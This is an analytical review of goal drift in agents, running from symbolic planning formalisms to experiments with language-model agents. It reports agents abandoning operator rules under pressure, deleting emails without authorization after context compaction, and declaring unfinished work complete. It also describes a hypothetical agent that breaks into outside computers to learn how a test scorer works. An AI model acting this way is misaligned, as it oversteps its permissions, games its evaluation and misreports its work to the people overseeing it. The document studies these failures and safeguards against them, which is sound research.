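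An outcome is the result of carrying out a plan. Wellman and Doyle allow it to be either the final state or the whole history of states that the agent passes through. Maintenance goals need the history, because they are conditions on every state. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possible outcomes and $\Omega_g$ the set of outcomes that satisfy the goal $g$. When an agent changes $g$ to $g'$, there are three possibilities:

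- The change preserves the goal if $\Omega_{g'} \subseteq \Omega_g$ and $\Omega_{g'}$ isn't empty. Whatever satisfies the new goal also satisfies the old one, though the new goal may be stricter.
- The change weakens the goal if $\Omega_g \subset \Omega_{g'}$, with the new set strictly larger. Everything that satisfied the old goal still counts, along with some outcomes that didn't count before.
- The change replaces the goal in every other case. The two sets may overlap partly or not at all, or the new goal may be impossible.

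Refining a goal into subgoals, as requirements engineers do, preserves it, while generalizing it weakens it. Eroding "high resolution" to "exactly medium" replaces the goal, as does exchanging the town centre for the neighbouring district. Dropping a goal is the most extreme way to weaken it, because an agent without a goal treats every outcome in $\Omega$ as acceptable.

A series of preserving changes preserves the goal, and a series of weakening changes weakens it, but a mixture of the two can replace it with a different goal. Suppose the rover abstracts "an image of site A" to "an image of some layered outcrop", then makes that concrete as "an image of site D". The first step weakens the goal and the second preserves the abstracted goal, but an image of site D does not satisfy a scientist who asked for site A. An agent that may weaken a goal without limit and then tighten it as it likes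 can turn it into any other goal in two steps. The agent therefore has to compare each new goal with the one that a person set, because a comparison with the previous version can miss the change.

### The operations side by side

The table applies this scheme to the main operations of each formalism. "Larger" and "smaller" describe the set of outcomes that satisfy the goal.

| Formalism | Operation | Effect on the set | Trigger | Who approves it | Record |
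|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal transformations | Generalize, abstract, retract | Larger | Too few resources | The designer, through preconditions and hierarchies | The new goal; the old one only if the designer adds a log |
| Goal transformations | Specialize, make concrete, insert | Smaller | Spare resources, a vague order or a new problem | The designer, in the same way | The new goal |
| Goal lifecycle | Select, expand, commit | Smaller | Normal progress | The agent's strategies | A goal node that separates given from added constraints |
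| Goal lifecycle | Repair, re-expand, defer | Unchanged | A notable event | The agent's strategies | The same goal node |
| Goal lifecycle | Formulate a new goal and abandon the old one | Any | A notable event | The agent's strategies | A new node; a link to the old goal is optional |
| BDI agents | Suspend, resume | Unchanged | The agent's decision or a designer's condition | The agent or the designer | The goal's record |
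| BDI agents | Drop, abort | All outcomes | Decision, success or failure | The agent or the designer | None, since the agent deletes the record |
| Ranked goals | Make a goal inactive | Larger until the goal is active again | A conflict with a higher goal | The author of the ranking | The full list |
| Goal networks | Split a goal with a method | Smaller | Planning | The engineer who wrote the methods | The goal, which stays beneath its subgoals |
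| Task networks | Split a task with a method | Undefined unless the task has stated effects | Planning | The engineer who wrote the methods | The plan, and perhaps its breakdown |
| Requirements engineering | Refine into subgoals | Smaller, if the domain properties are true | Design | Engineers and the people they work for | A goal model with parent links |
| Requirements engineering | Weaken because of an obstacle | Larger | An obstacle that might occur | Engineers and the people they work for | The revised goal model |
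| RELAX | Loosen a marked requirement | Larger, within a stated range | Conditions during operation | The designer, in advance | The requirement and its range |

Harland and colleagues' rules for BDI agents never alter a goal's success condition. An agent that follows them either has a goal or has given it up, so a single goal can't change gradually. An agent with a separate goal for each site could still drop those goals one at a time.

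### How the rover's goal wears away

To keep the numbers small, suppose that the rover's camera has only two settings, low and high. For each site the rover can deliver no image, a low-resolution one or a high-resolution one, which gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ combinations. It can also be on time or late, so there are 54 outcomes, and only one of them satisfies the original goal. Five changes can make the goal meaningless:

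| Change | What satisfies the goal afterwards | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | High-resolution images of A, B and C, on time | 1 |
| Accept low resolution | Images of A, B and C, on time | $2^3 = 8$ |
| Drop the deadline | Images of A, B and C, at any time | $8 \times 2 = 16$ |
| Retract site C | Images of A and B, at any time | $2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ |
| Retract site B | An image of A, at any time | $2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 36$ |
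| Retract site A | Anything | 54 |

The rover could have a good reason for each change. The battery runs low in the morning, so the rover accepts coarser images. If it lowers the resolution at one site at a time, the count doubles with each change, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The rover's wheels slip, and it gives up the deadline. A landslide blocks the way to C, a dust storm hides B, and at dusk the battery is too low for the drive to A. After all these changes, the rover can satisfy its goal without leaving its base.

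The outcome that the scientists first asked for satisfies every goal in the series, but a planner that looks for plans that are short or use few resources will choose the least demanding outcome available. After the second change, a planner that minimizes power use would take three coarse images and send them late, even if the battery had recovered.

MIDCA's developers saw that repeated retraction could leave an agent with no goals, and they write that it should use goal transformations "conservatively and with caution". They don't define "conservatively". It could mean changing a goal only when the planner fails, but the rover in the example follows that rule at every step and still ends up with nothing to do, because enough things go wrong. It could also mean making the smallest change that helps, in line with their view that an agent should alter a goal minimally, but the rover's changes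 are all small if it measures each from the previous goal.

Counting the outcomes that satisfy a goal is also a poor way to measure how small a change is. Starting from the original goal, retracting site C allows 3 satisfying outcomes, while accepting low resolution at all three sites allows 8, so retracting C counts as the more conservative change. But scientists who want to compare the rock at the three sites would probably prefer three coarse images to two sharp ones. The count also depends on how finely the designer divides up the outcomes. If the camera also had a medium setting, accepting any resolution would allow 27 outcomes instead of 8.

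### What a bare goal leaves out

The goal formula lacks the scientists' preference among outcomes. Wellman and Doyle illustrate this with an old example from planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how good the bananas are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas, yet a planner that uses only the goal treats all outcomes with bananas as equally good.

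They propose a definition that makes a weaker claim about the outcomes. Describe each outcome by whether the condition $\gamma$ holds and by everything else about it, $r$. Then $\gamma$ is a goal if

$$(\gamma, r) \succsim (\neg\gamma, r) \quad \text{for every } r \text{ that is possible with both}$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". So having bananas is a goal if the monkey is never worse off with them than without them when all else is equal. The definition doesn't imply that every outcome with bananas is better than every outcome without them.

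A set of goals gives a partial ranking of outcomes. One outcome is at least as good as another if both are alike in everything the goals don't cover and the first satisfies every goal that the second does. If $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ are three separate goals, the rover can satisfy eight combinations of them, which form 28 pairs. The goals rank 19 of these pairs, such as A and B above A alone. The other 9 are unranked, such as A against B, or A and B together against C. Whenever the rover has to choose which site to give up, it is choosing between combinations that the goals don't rank.

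If the objective is a ranking of outcomes, comparing the sets of outcomes that satisfy the old and new goals doesn't fully settle whether the new goal serves the objective. A rover that keeps its goal unchanged could still serve the objective badly if it delivers the three images by driving over soil that the scientists meant to sample next. A replacement goal can also serve the objective well. Roberts and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that detects a nearby ship while measuring the saltiness of the sea. Depending on its location, its mission and whose ship it is, the vehicle may need to contact the ship, hide from it, or go home and warn its operator. Hiding or going home may leave the measurements unfinished, but the operator might prefer either to a complete set of measurements.

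The ranking also shows a problem with retraction. Wellman and Doyle point out that when a conjunction is a goal, its parts needn't be goals. For example, the rover's goal may be to have a warm camera and a picture, but a warm camera without a picture only drains the battery. Retraction removes one condition and keeps the rest, as if each had value of its own. If the scientists can use the images only as a set of three, photographing A and B wastes power once the rover has retracted site C.

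### Drift without a change to the stored goal

An agent can also move away from its objective while its main goal stays the same, for example by keeping a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. Wellman and Doyle describe a person who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. Wearing a raincoat is therefore not a goal in itself, all else being equal. If a planner adopts it as a standing goal while it is raining, the person will still be wearing the coat when the sun comes out. Under the BDI rules, the rover's heating subgoal can likewise remain after the photograph no longer requires it. Wellman and Doyle suggest restating such a goal in more fundamental terms, such as "I am dry", or making it conditional. The rover's subgoal could be to keep the camera warm while an exposure is still to come.

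A false belief about the world has a similar effect. If the rover replaces "site A" with "grid square 14" and its map is off by one square, it sends a sharp image of the wrong rock before sunset and records the goal as fully achieved. Comparing the two formulas would reveal no fault in either, just as no component was at fault when the plane aquaplaned on the wet runway.

The agent can also loosen the test for whether an outcome satisfies the goal, as the vehicle in the current does when it widens its expected band. Suppose the rover's software counts an image as high resolution if its sharpness score is above 0.8. Dust settles on the lens, every image scores about 0.7, and the software recalibrates the threshold to 0.65 to match recent data. The stored goal still contains the word "high", and the software logs no change of goal, but more outcomes now count as success, much as they would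 after an erosion.

The goal lifecycle also lets an agent abandon a goal for one that needn't resemble it. In Roberts and colleagues' project on aircraft that fly alongside human pilots, the agent has standing desires, such as ensuring human safety. If an enemy shoots down a crewed aircraft in the team, the event agitates this desire, and the agent formulates the goal of defending the crash site. Most commanders would probably approve, but the new goal doesn't follow from the old mission, so only the desire justifies it. If a designer sets the desire to react too easily, the agent may leave its mission for minor incidents, and comparing the old and new goals won't distinguish good switches from bad ones.

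### Changing goals under a fixed objective

One could reply that none of these changes matters as long as something above the goals stays fixed. The clearest case is Paredes and Ruml's harvester, which abandons one food source for another whenever this earns more reward. They suggest treating its goal as the number of deliveries it can expect to complete within its planning horizon (how far ahead it looks). Each new observation can change that number, so the harvester may have a new goal at every step, but its reward function never changes. These changes aren't goal drift if the reward function expresses what the operator wants.

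The reply is sound for that case, but a fixed higher goal protects the objective only if it ranks outcomes, as a reward function does. The fixed higher goal of MIDCA's agent requires just that its tower goal be achievable, which the empty goal satisfies.

The ranking must also match the operator's. On a trip that earns the harvester 36 points, a planner would accept three enemy encounters at 10 points each, because it would still come out 6 points ahead. Whether the operator would accept them depends on what an encounter does to a harvester. The planner doesn't consider this when it changes goals, because the point values already determine whether the trip is worthwhile.

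The planner may also fall short of its own objective. Paredes and Ruml's planner ignores rewards beyond its horizon. They set the horizon to 20 steps in the resource-gathering run, enough to fetch food from nine cells away, and to 10 steps in the exploration run. With a 10-step horizon, food six cells away would look worthless because the round trip takes 12 moves. A harvester that ignored it would be giving up a goal that its reward function favours.

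Finally, other agents may depend on the lower goal. Wellman and Doyle note that adopting a goal in a planning system both expresses that a state is desirable and commits the agent to pursuing it, but their definition covers only desirability. Suppose a second rover is waiting at site C to take a joint measurement, and the first rover finds that site D now scores higher. Switching to D would raise the score but leave the second rover waiting. A fixed objective justifies the switch only if the score includes the harm of breaking such arrangements, and even then the first rover ought to tell the second.

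### Safeguards that the formalisms contain

Comparing each new goal with the original would stop small changes from adding up. An agent that keeps its goals in a ranked list avoids this buildup automatically if it recomputes its chosen goals whenever the world changes, as Khan and Lespérance propose in *A Logical Account of Prioritized Goals and their Dynamics*. Its chosen goals then depend on the list and the current situation, so earlier compromises have no lasting effect unless they changed the situation. The function $\beta$ instead starts from the current goal, so earlier compromises carry over. MIDCA could compare new goals with the original without much new machinery, since the trace its metacognitive cycle reads already lists the goals the agent selected before the change.

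The agent also needs a rule for when a changed goal is too far from the original. It isn't enough that every outcome satisfying the original still satisfies the new goal, because the goal that anything satisfies passes this test. Somebody has to state the weakest acceptable goal, $w$, and the agent can then require

$$\Omega_{g'} \subseteq \Omega_w$$

Suppose the scientists would accept images of at least two sites at any resolution, on time. Twenty of the 54 outcomes satisfy this. The rover may then lower the resolution everywhere, but dropping the deadline fails the test. After lowering the resolution, it may also retract site C, which gives 12 satisfying outcomes, all among the 20. If it then retracts site B too, 18 outcomes satisfy the goal. That is still fewer than 20, but some of the 18 have an image of A alone, so the change fails. The test also allows some replacements, such as giving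 up C and later exchanging B for C. People who use RELAX or obstacle analysis already choose such limits in advance, but an agent without a stated limit has to guess one.

A rule against deleting the lifecycle's given constraints would be stricter, since the agent's goal could then never become weaker than the one it received. But the rover's sites, resolution and deadline are all given, so when its battery runs low it could only report failure or wait for instructions. The rule also has to cover dropping goals. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a very simple strategy in which an agent drops any goal when hard constraints are violated. Under that strategy, adding hard constraints to keep the agent on its task would give it more occasions to abandon the task.

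Recorded reasons, such as the one attached to a persistent goal or the parent links in a goal model, are most useful for catching subgoals that have lost their purpose. If the rover stores the heating subgoal with the reason "an exposure is still to come", it can drop the subgoal when that is no longer true. Recorded reasons can also help with false beliefs, if the agent stores the belief as a reason and can check it. They do little against gradual weakening, because every change in the rover's log for the day would have a true and sensible reason, such as the low battery in the morning and again at dusk.

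All three safeguards depend on the agent's own records, so they would miss the errors of the rover that photographed the wrong rock and the one that recalibrated its standard for a sharp image. In both cases, the records show an unchanged goal and a success. Somebody has to look at the images to catch those errors.

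## Do language-model agents drift from their goals in these ways?

The rover that photographed the wrong rock still had a readable goal formula, but an agent built on a language model usually has none. Its goal is ordinary text, such as "photograph sites A, B and C at high resolution and send the images before sunset". A program puts this text at the start of the model's context, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. The model writes the next action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats.

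This loop contains no function $\beta$. If the agent starts to take medium-resolution pictures, no log entry records an erosion, and the instruction at the top of the context still specifies high resolution. Researchers have to infer a change of goal from the agent's behavior. An agent that takes coarse pictures may have lowered its standard, lost the instruction, misread it, or failed to work the camera, and only some experiments can distinguish these causes.

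### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for goal drift in a simulated stock market. The agent manages a fictional firm's portfolio, and each step is one quarter, in which it sees new prices and uses tools to buy and sell. Its system prompt (the operator's opening instructions) gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves one of the two goals, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

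The researchers introduced the competing goal through texts in the agent's environment, none of which contained an instruction to change its goal. The agent read news about the success of rival funds, emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once it had strayed, it also read articles that praised its new strategy.

Let $\phi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks that fit its goal. Arike and colleagues compared $\phi_e$, the share in a test run, with $\phi_b$, the share in a run without pressure:

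$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all 2024 models that have long since been superseded. After 30 quarters under pressure, the agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The drift almost disappeared when the researchers added a few sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

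The large effect of a few sentences suggests that some of the drift came from a defensible reading of the weaker prompt, which the stronger prompt rules out. A human manager whose stakeholders kept asking for lower emissions might conclude that her brief was out of date. Drift is a change that the people who set the goal haven't agreed to, and a fund's stakeholders have some claim to be among those people.

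In another version, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions, and to switch once the fund's assets reached a certain value. Profit was a subgoal with a completion test. An agent that keeps pursuing it past that point resembles the rover that keeps heating its camera after the last photograph. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and drift grew with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for its purchases was never above zero in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters.

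The agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely correctly when there was no outside pressure, but kept more of its old portfolio the longer the profit phase lasted. In BDI terms, it dropped the subgoal without doing the clean-up.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word). Most of the drift went away, so distance from the instructions explains little of it. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that models tend to continue the pattern of behaviour they find in the context, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant. The test also shows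 a limit of the drift score, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools and so receives the maximum score without pursuing any other goal.

### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models did much better on the same task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a strongly worded prompt, all of these showed zero or near-zero drift under 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers kept for comparison, drifted more than that. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, too.

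They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but the rest of the context showed an agent pursuing the other one. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, kept pursuing the wrong goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

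A language model therefore has two sources for its goal, the instructions and the record of the agent's actions, and these can conflict. A model that follows the record carries over earlier compromises, as $\beta$ does. But the original instruction is still in its context, so it can return to the original goal, and some models do.

When the models took over from a transcript by GPT-4o mini and had to leave a temporary goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held, as the older models had. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent was explicitly instructed in the prompt to use its whole budget, including the stocks it held.

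They also tested the opposite failure. After 15 quarters with the profit goal, they changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without a message announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched. An agent that keeps a goal after its operator has replaced it is too committed, much like the single-minded agent in Rao and Georgeff's scheme, which ignores a cancellation. The experiment doesn't show whether the two models that kept the old goal missed the new text or gave it less weight than their own earlier behaviour.

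In a second simulated setting, an emergency room, the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths gave it reasons to go by medical need instead. Most models kept to their instructions and recovered better from a bad transcript than in the stock-market simulation. Menon and colleagues suspect this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. How much an agent drifts therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

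### When instructions conflict with a model's values

Tests on coding agents show that a good result in one setting guarantees little in another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 small programming tasks in a row and a standing rule in the system prompt. In one experiment, the rule was to pass on full user records without anonymising them, which an authorised data agreement allowed. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the rule, ranging from friendly remarks by colleagues to notices about legal trouble. After each task, a program checked whether the agent had followed the rule.

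GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule about user records without such comments, but broke it nearly every time with them. In another experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. With comments arguing against it, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and in all ten runs by the ninth task. The same model had kept to its goal in the stock market experiment. When the researchers reversed the rules, so that the prompt favoured privacy or security and the comments favoured convenience, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke them, but Grok Code Fast 1 did give up a privacy rule under pressure.

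The agents kept their main goal, since they went on writing the features that users asked for, but they replaced one constraint with its opposite. No outcome satisfies both versions, because an agent can't both anonymise a record and leave it as it is. The closest match among the symbolic systems is the aircraft agent whose standing desire for human safety can override its mission. But a designer wrote that desire down and could adjust how easily it is triggered. A language model's values come from training, and an operator can find out how strong they are only by testing.

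A broken rule may not always count as drift. One of the comments was worded as a mandatory notice, effective immediately, that forbade what the system prompt required. An employee who found such a notice would probably stop and ask. The agent's mistake may have been to act on the notice without asking, but the experiment scored only whether the code kept the rule.

### Rules that a summary leaves out

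In these experiments, the original instruction stayed in the agent's context, but it may not on longer jobs. A context has a maximum size, and an agent that works for hours can fill it. The surrounding program then has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the old text and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether summaries preserve an agent's instructions, using leading models from early 2026. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose source code it couldn't see. The prompt gave three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The models were asked to include in their summaries any constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 left out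 an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

The loss grew with each round. Across the models, the first summary lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, though few runs lasted that long. The model writes each summary from a context that begins with the previous one, so a rule that drops out once cannot return. If $w$ is the condition that the program works and $r_1, r_2, r_3$ are the rules, the goal in the context moves step by step from $w \wedge r_1 \wedge r_2 \wedge r_3$ towards $w$ alone. This closely matches retraction, and it weakens the goal, because a copied program now satisfies it. But MIDCA retracts a condition for a stated reason, such as a shortage of resources, while here the condition disappears as a side effect of shortening a text.

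Agents lose some kinds of instruction more than others. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding-agent sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They explain that an agent can reread its own files to recover what it is building, but a rule about how to behave may exist only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest contexts, benchmark scores hardly changed however often the program compacted the context, so a developer who watches only the scores won't notice the loss.

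A missing rule matters only if it changes what the agent does. Salle and colleagues couldn't show this, because cheating in their runs began before the first summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change in an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. The agent was asked to suggest which emails to delete and told not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule.

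The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, but in 47 of those 75 the agent still deleted nothing. Even when the user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be partly because a summary can also rewrite the task. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a job of deleting promotional emails and spam. Restoring the rule does not undo this replacement of the goal.

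*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of the missing rule. In one scenario, a company rule forbids email to outsiders, the agent does other work for a while, and then a user asks it to email an external lawyer. Across seven models and nine such tasks, no agent broke its rule while the rule was visible, but after one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. With GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summaries by hand. The agent broke the rule in 60% of episodes when he removed it from the summary, and in none when he put it back.

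He then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Each figure comes from only 15 episodes, but the differences between the rows are much larger than most differences within them. GLM-5.1 looked reliable mainly because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke the rule about half the time. As in the takeover experiments, an agent can go wrong because of what another model left in its context.

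Chen found that violations of organisation-specific rules rose most, from 0% to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database, rose by only 6 percentage points, presumably because training had already taught the models to respect them. He also set a tight word limit on the summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% as he raised it from 15 words to 300. The 30% therefore applies to aggressive compaction, not to agents in general.

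The studies also differ in how many rules survived. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% of instructions in real sessions survived. Much of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. Wang and colleagues used mostly small open models and built many of their long contexts by joining unrelated conversations, which makes a rule at the start look irrelevant. GPT-5.4 mini, their strongest summariser, kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules depending on the type of conversation.

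An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but met the requirements every time. None of the goal transformations describes this, because the stored goal is intact but the agent no longer acts on part of it. An operator who checks only the requirements would miss the failure.

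### Keeping the rules out of the summary

One remedy is to treat the operator's rules differently from the rest of the context. Wang and colleagues built a component that collects a user's standing instructions separately and attaches them to every summary, and more than 90% of the instructions then survived. Chen's version copies the rules back in after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and no agent in his main experiment broke a rule protected this way. Compaction also had no effect on rules he put in the system message instead, which many programs never summarise.

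This uses the lifecycle's division between given and added constraints, and adds the rule that the agent may not delete the given ones. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, uses a simpler form. After each compaction, its program keeps the original task prompt, adds the new summary and the latest action with its result, and removes the rest. The agent can then always compare its current work with the original request. But if a user says "don't touch the payments folder" in the third hour, that given constraint isn't in the original prompt, so the summary has to include it. A separate list of instructions covers that case if something also removes the instructions the user has withdrawn.

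### Staying on task for hours

The most recent evidence suggests that current models rarely drift from their main goal. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from written specifications. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand model calls, and the program compacted the context several times. The researchers divided each development log into four quarters, sampled operations from each, and had a language model judge whether each operation still served the task, including any approved changes to it. The judge found that 100% of the sampled operations by GPT-6 Astra did, compared with 99.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1% for Kimi K3.

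They also checked whether each operation followed the agent's initial plan. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its plan in every sampled operation during the first half but in only 91.4% during the last quarter, though all of its work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote its plan. Comparing the agent's work only with its first plan would therefore have mistaken replanning for drift.

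Several features of the test favour the agents. Nobody pressed them to do something else, the specification stayed fixed apart from approved changes, and much of their progress was in files they could reread. Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does least harm under these conditions. As one would expect from their findings, the few real violations concerned how the agent should work, such as when it began writing code after being asked only to plan. Excluding such cases raises Kimi K3's figure from 96.1% to 99.3%.

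The measure also doesn't detect erosion. If the specification asks for ten kinds of enemy and the agent settles for six, each operation still serves the game. The best agent earned 64.7 of 100 points on tests of the required functions, so the finished games did fall short. But the scoring of the logs doesn't separate requirements the agent gave up from those it overlooked or tried and failed to meet.

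Erosion of a quantity is easier to test because the items can be counted. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct valid items from a software repository, or to complete a set number of work units, and used a separate program to verify the count. Agents often stopped early, submitted duplicates or declared the work finished when it wasn't. This looks like lowering the goal from "100 items" to "80 items", but the agent could equally have kept the target and lost count. When a controller outside the model tracked progress, success rose to 69–78% on the collection task, and to 25–50% in some work-unit settings where standard controllers had completed nothing. That suggests poor tracking explains at least part of the failure, because a better record of progress shouldn't help an agent that has lowered its target.

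An agent can also do serious damage while staying on its task. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent's hacking skills in a setting that should be isolated, and the agent breaks into an outside company's computers to learn how the test's scorer works. This looks more like a subgoal pursued too far than a change of goal. Knowing how the scorer works helps the agent score well, and nothing in a goal of scoring well rules out the break-in. The evaluator's objective is to learn what the agent can do in a contained setting, which does rule it out, so the agent's goal differs widely from that objective. But if the agent's goal never included those limits, it hasn't changed, and "drift" is a misleading word for the difference.

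### Goals that a product stores

Disagreements over what counts as drift would be easier to resolve if an agent's goal and every approved change to it were recorded. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no accepted criterion for goal drift. It contrasts an agent that changes its priorities because of new intelligence with one that acts on a mistaken reading of the commander's intent, and treats telling them apart as an open problem. Action logs alone may look the same in both cases.

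Some products now store the goal outside the conversation. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a user can attach a goal to a thread of work, and the agent keeps going until it meets the goal or something stops it. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends that a goal include the desired outcome, the evidence that will prove it, the constraints to respect, and when to stop and report that no path remains. This comes close to a BDI goal with success and failure conditions, except that it is all text for the model to interpret.

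A Codex goal can be active, paused, complete or budget-limited. A budget-limited goal is one for which the agent has used up its allowance, which OpenAI stresses is different from finishing. The model may start a goal, and may mark one complete if the evidence supports it. Only the user or the system, not the agent, can pause, resume or clear a goal. According to Vaughan's blog post *Goal Mode* (2026), a paused goal now stays paused when the user reopens the thread, which prevents the agent from restarting expensive work by accident.

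The agent is still free to judge when the goal is complete. OpenAI uses the goal text as the starting prompt and the criterion for completion, and requires the model to check it against files, tests and logs. If the model accepts weaker evidence than the user had in mind, the thread shows the original goal marked "complete", just as the rover's record did after the rover lowered its threshold for a sharp image. Goals with a number and a test, such as a response time below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark, leave the model much less room to do this than "improve performance".

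None of the four states marks a goal as changed. The user can edit the goal text while the agent is working, and a new goal command replaces the active goal (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI /goal*). The software sends a notice that the goal has been updated, but the edited goal has the same "active" state as the original. To check later whether the agent drifted, someone would need the earlier text and the time of the edit as well as the state.

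The same gap appears when one agent passes work to another. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different makers could cooperate, gives each task a state, such as submitted, working, input-required, completed, failed, canceled or rejected. From these states, the first agent can learn whether the second has accepted the task and whether it has finished, but not whether it has changed its goal. A second rover that lowers the resolution of an image it agreed to deliver can still mark the task as "completed".
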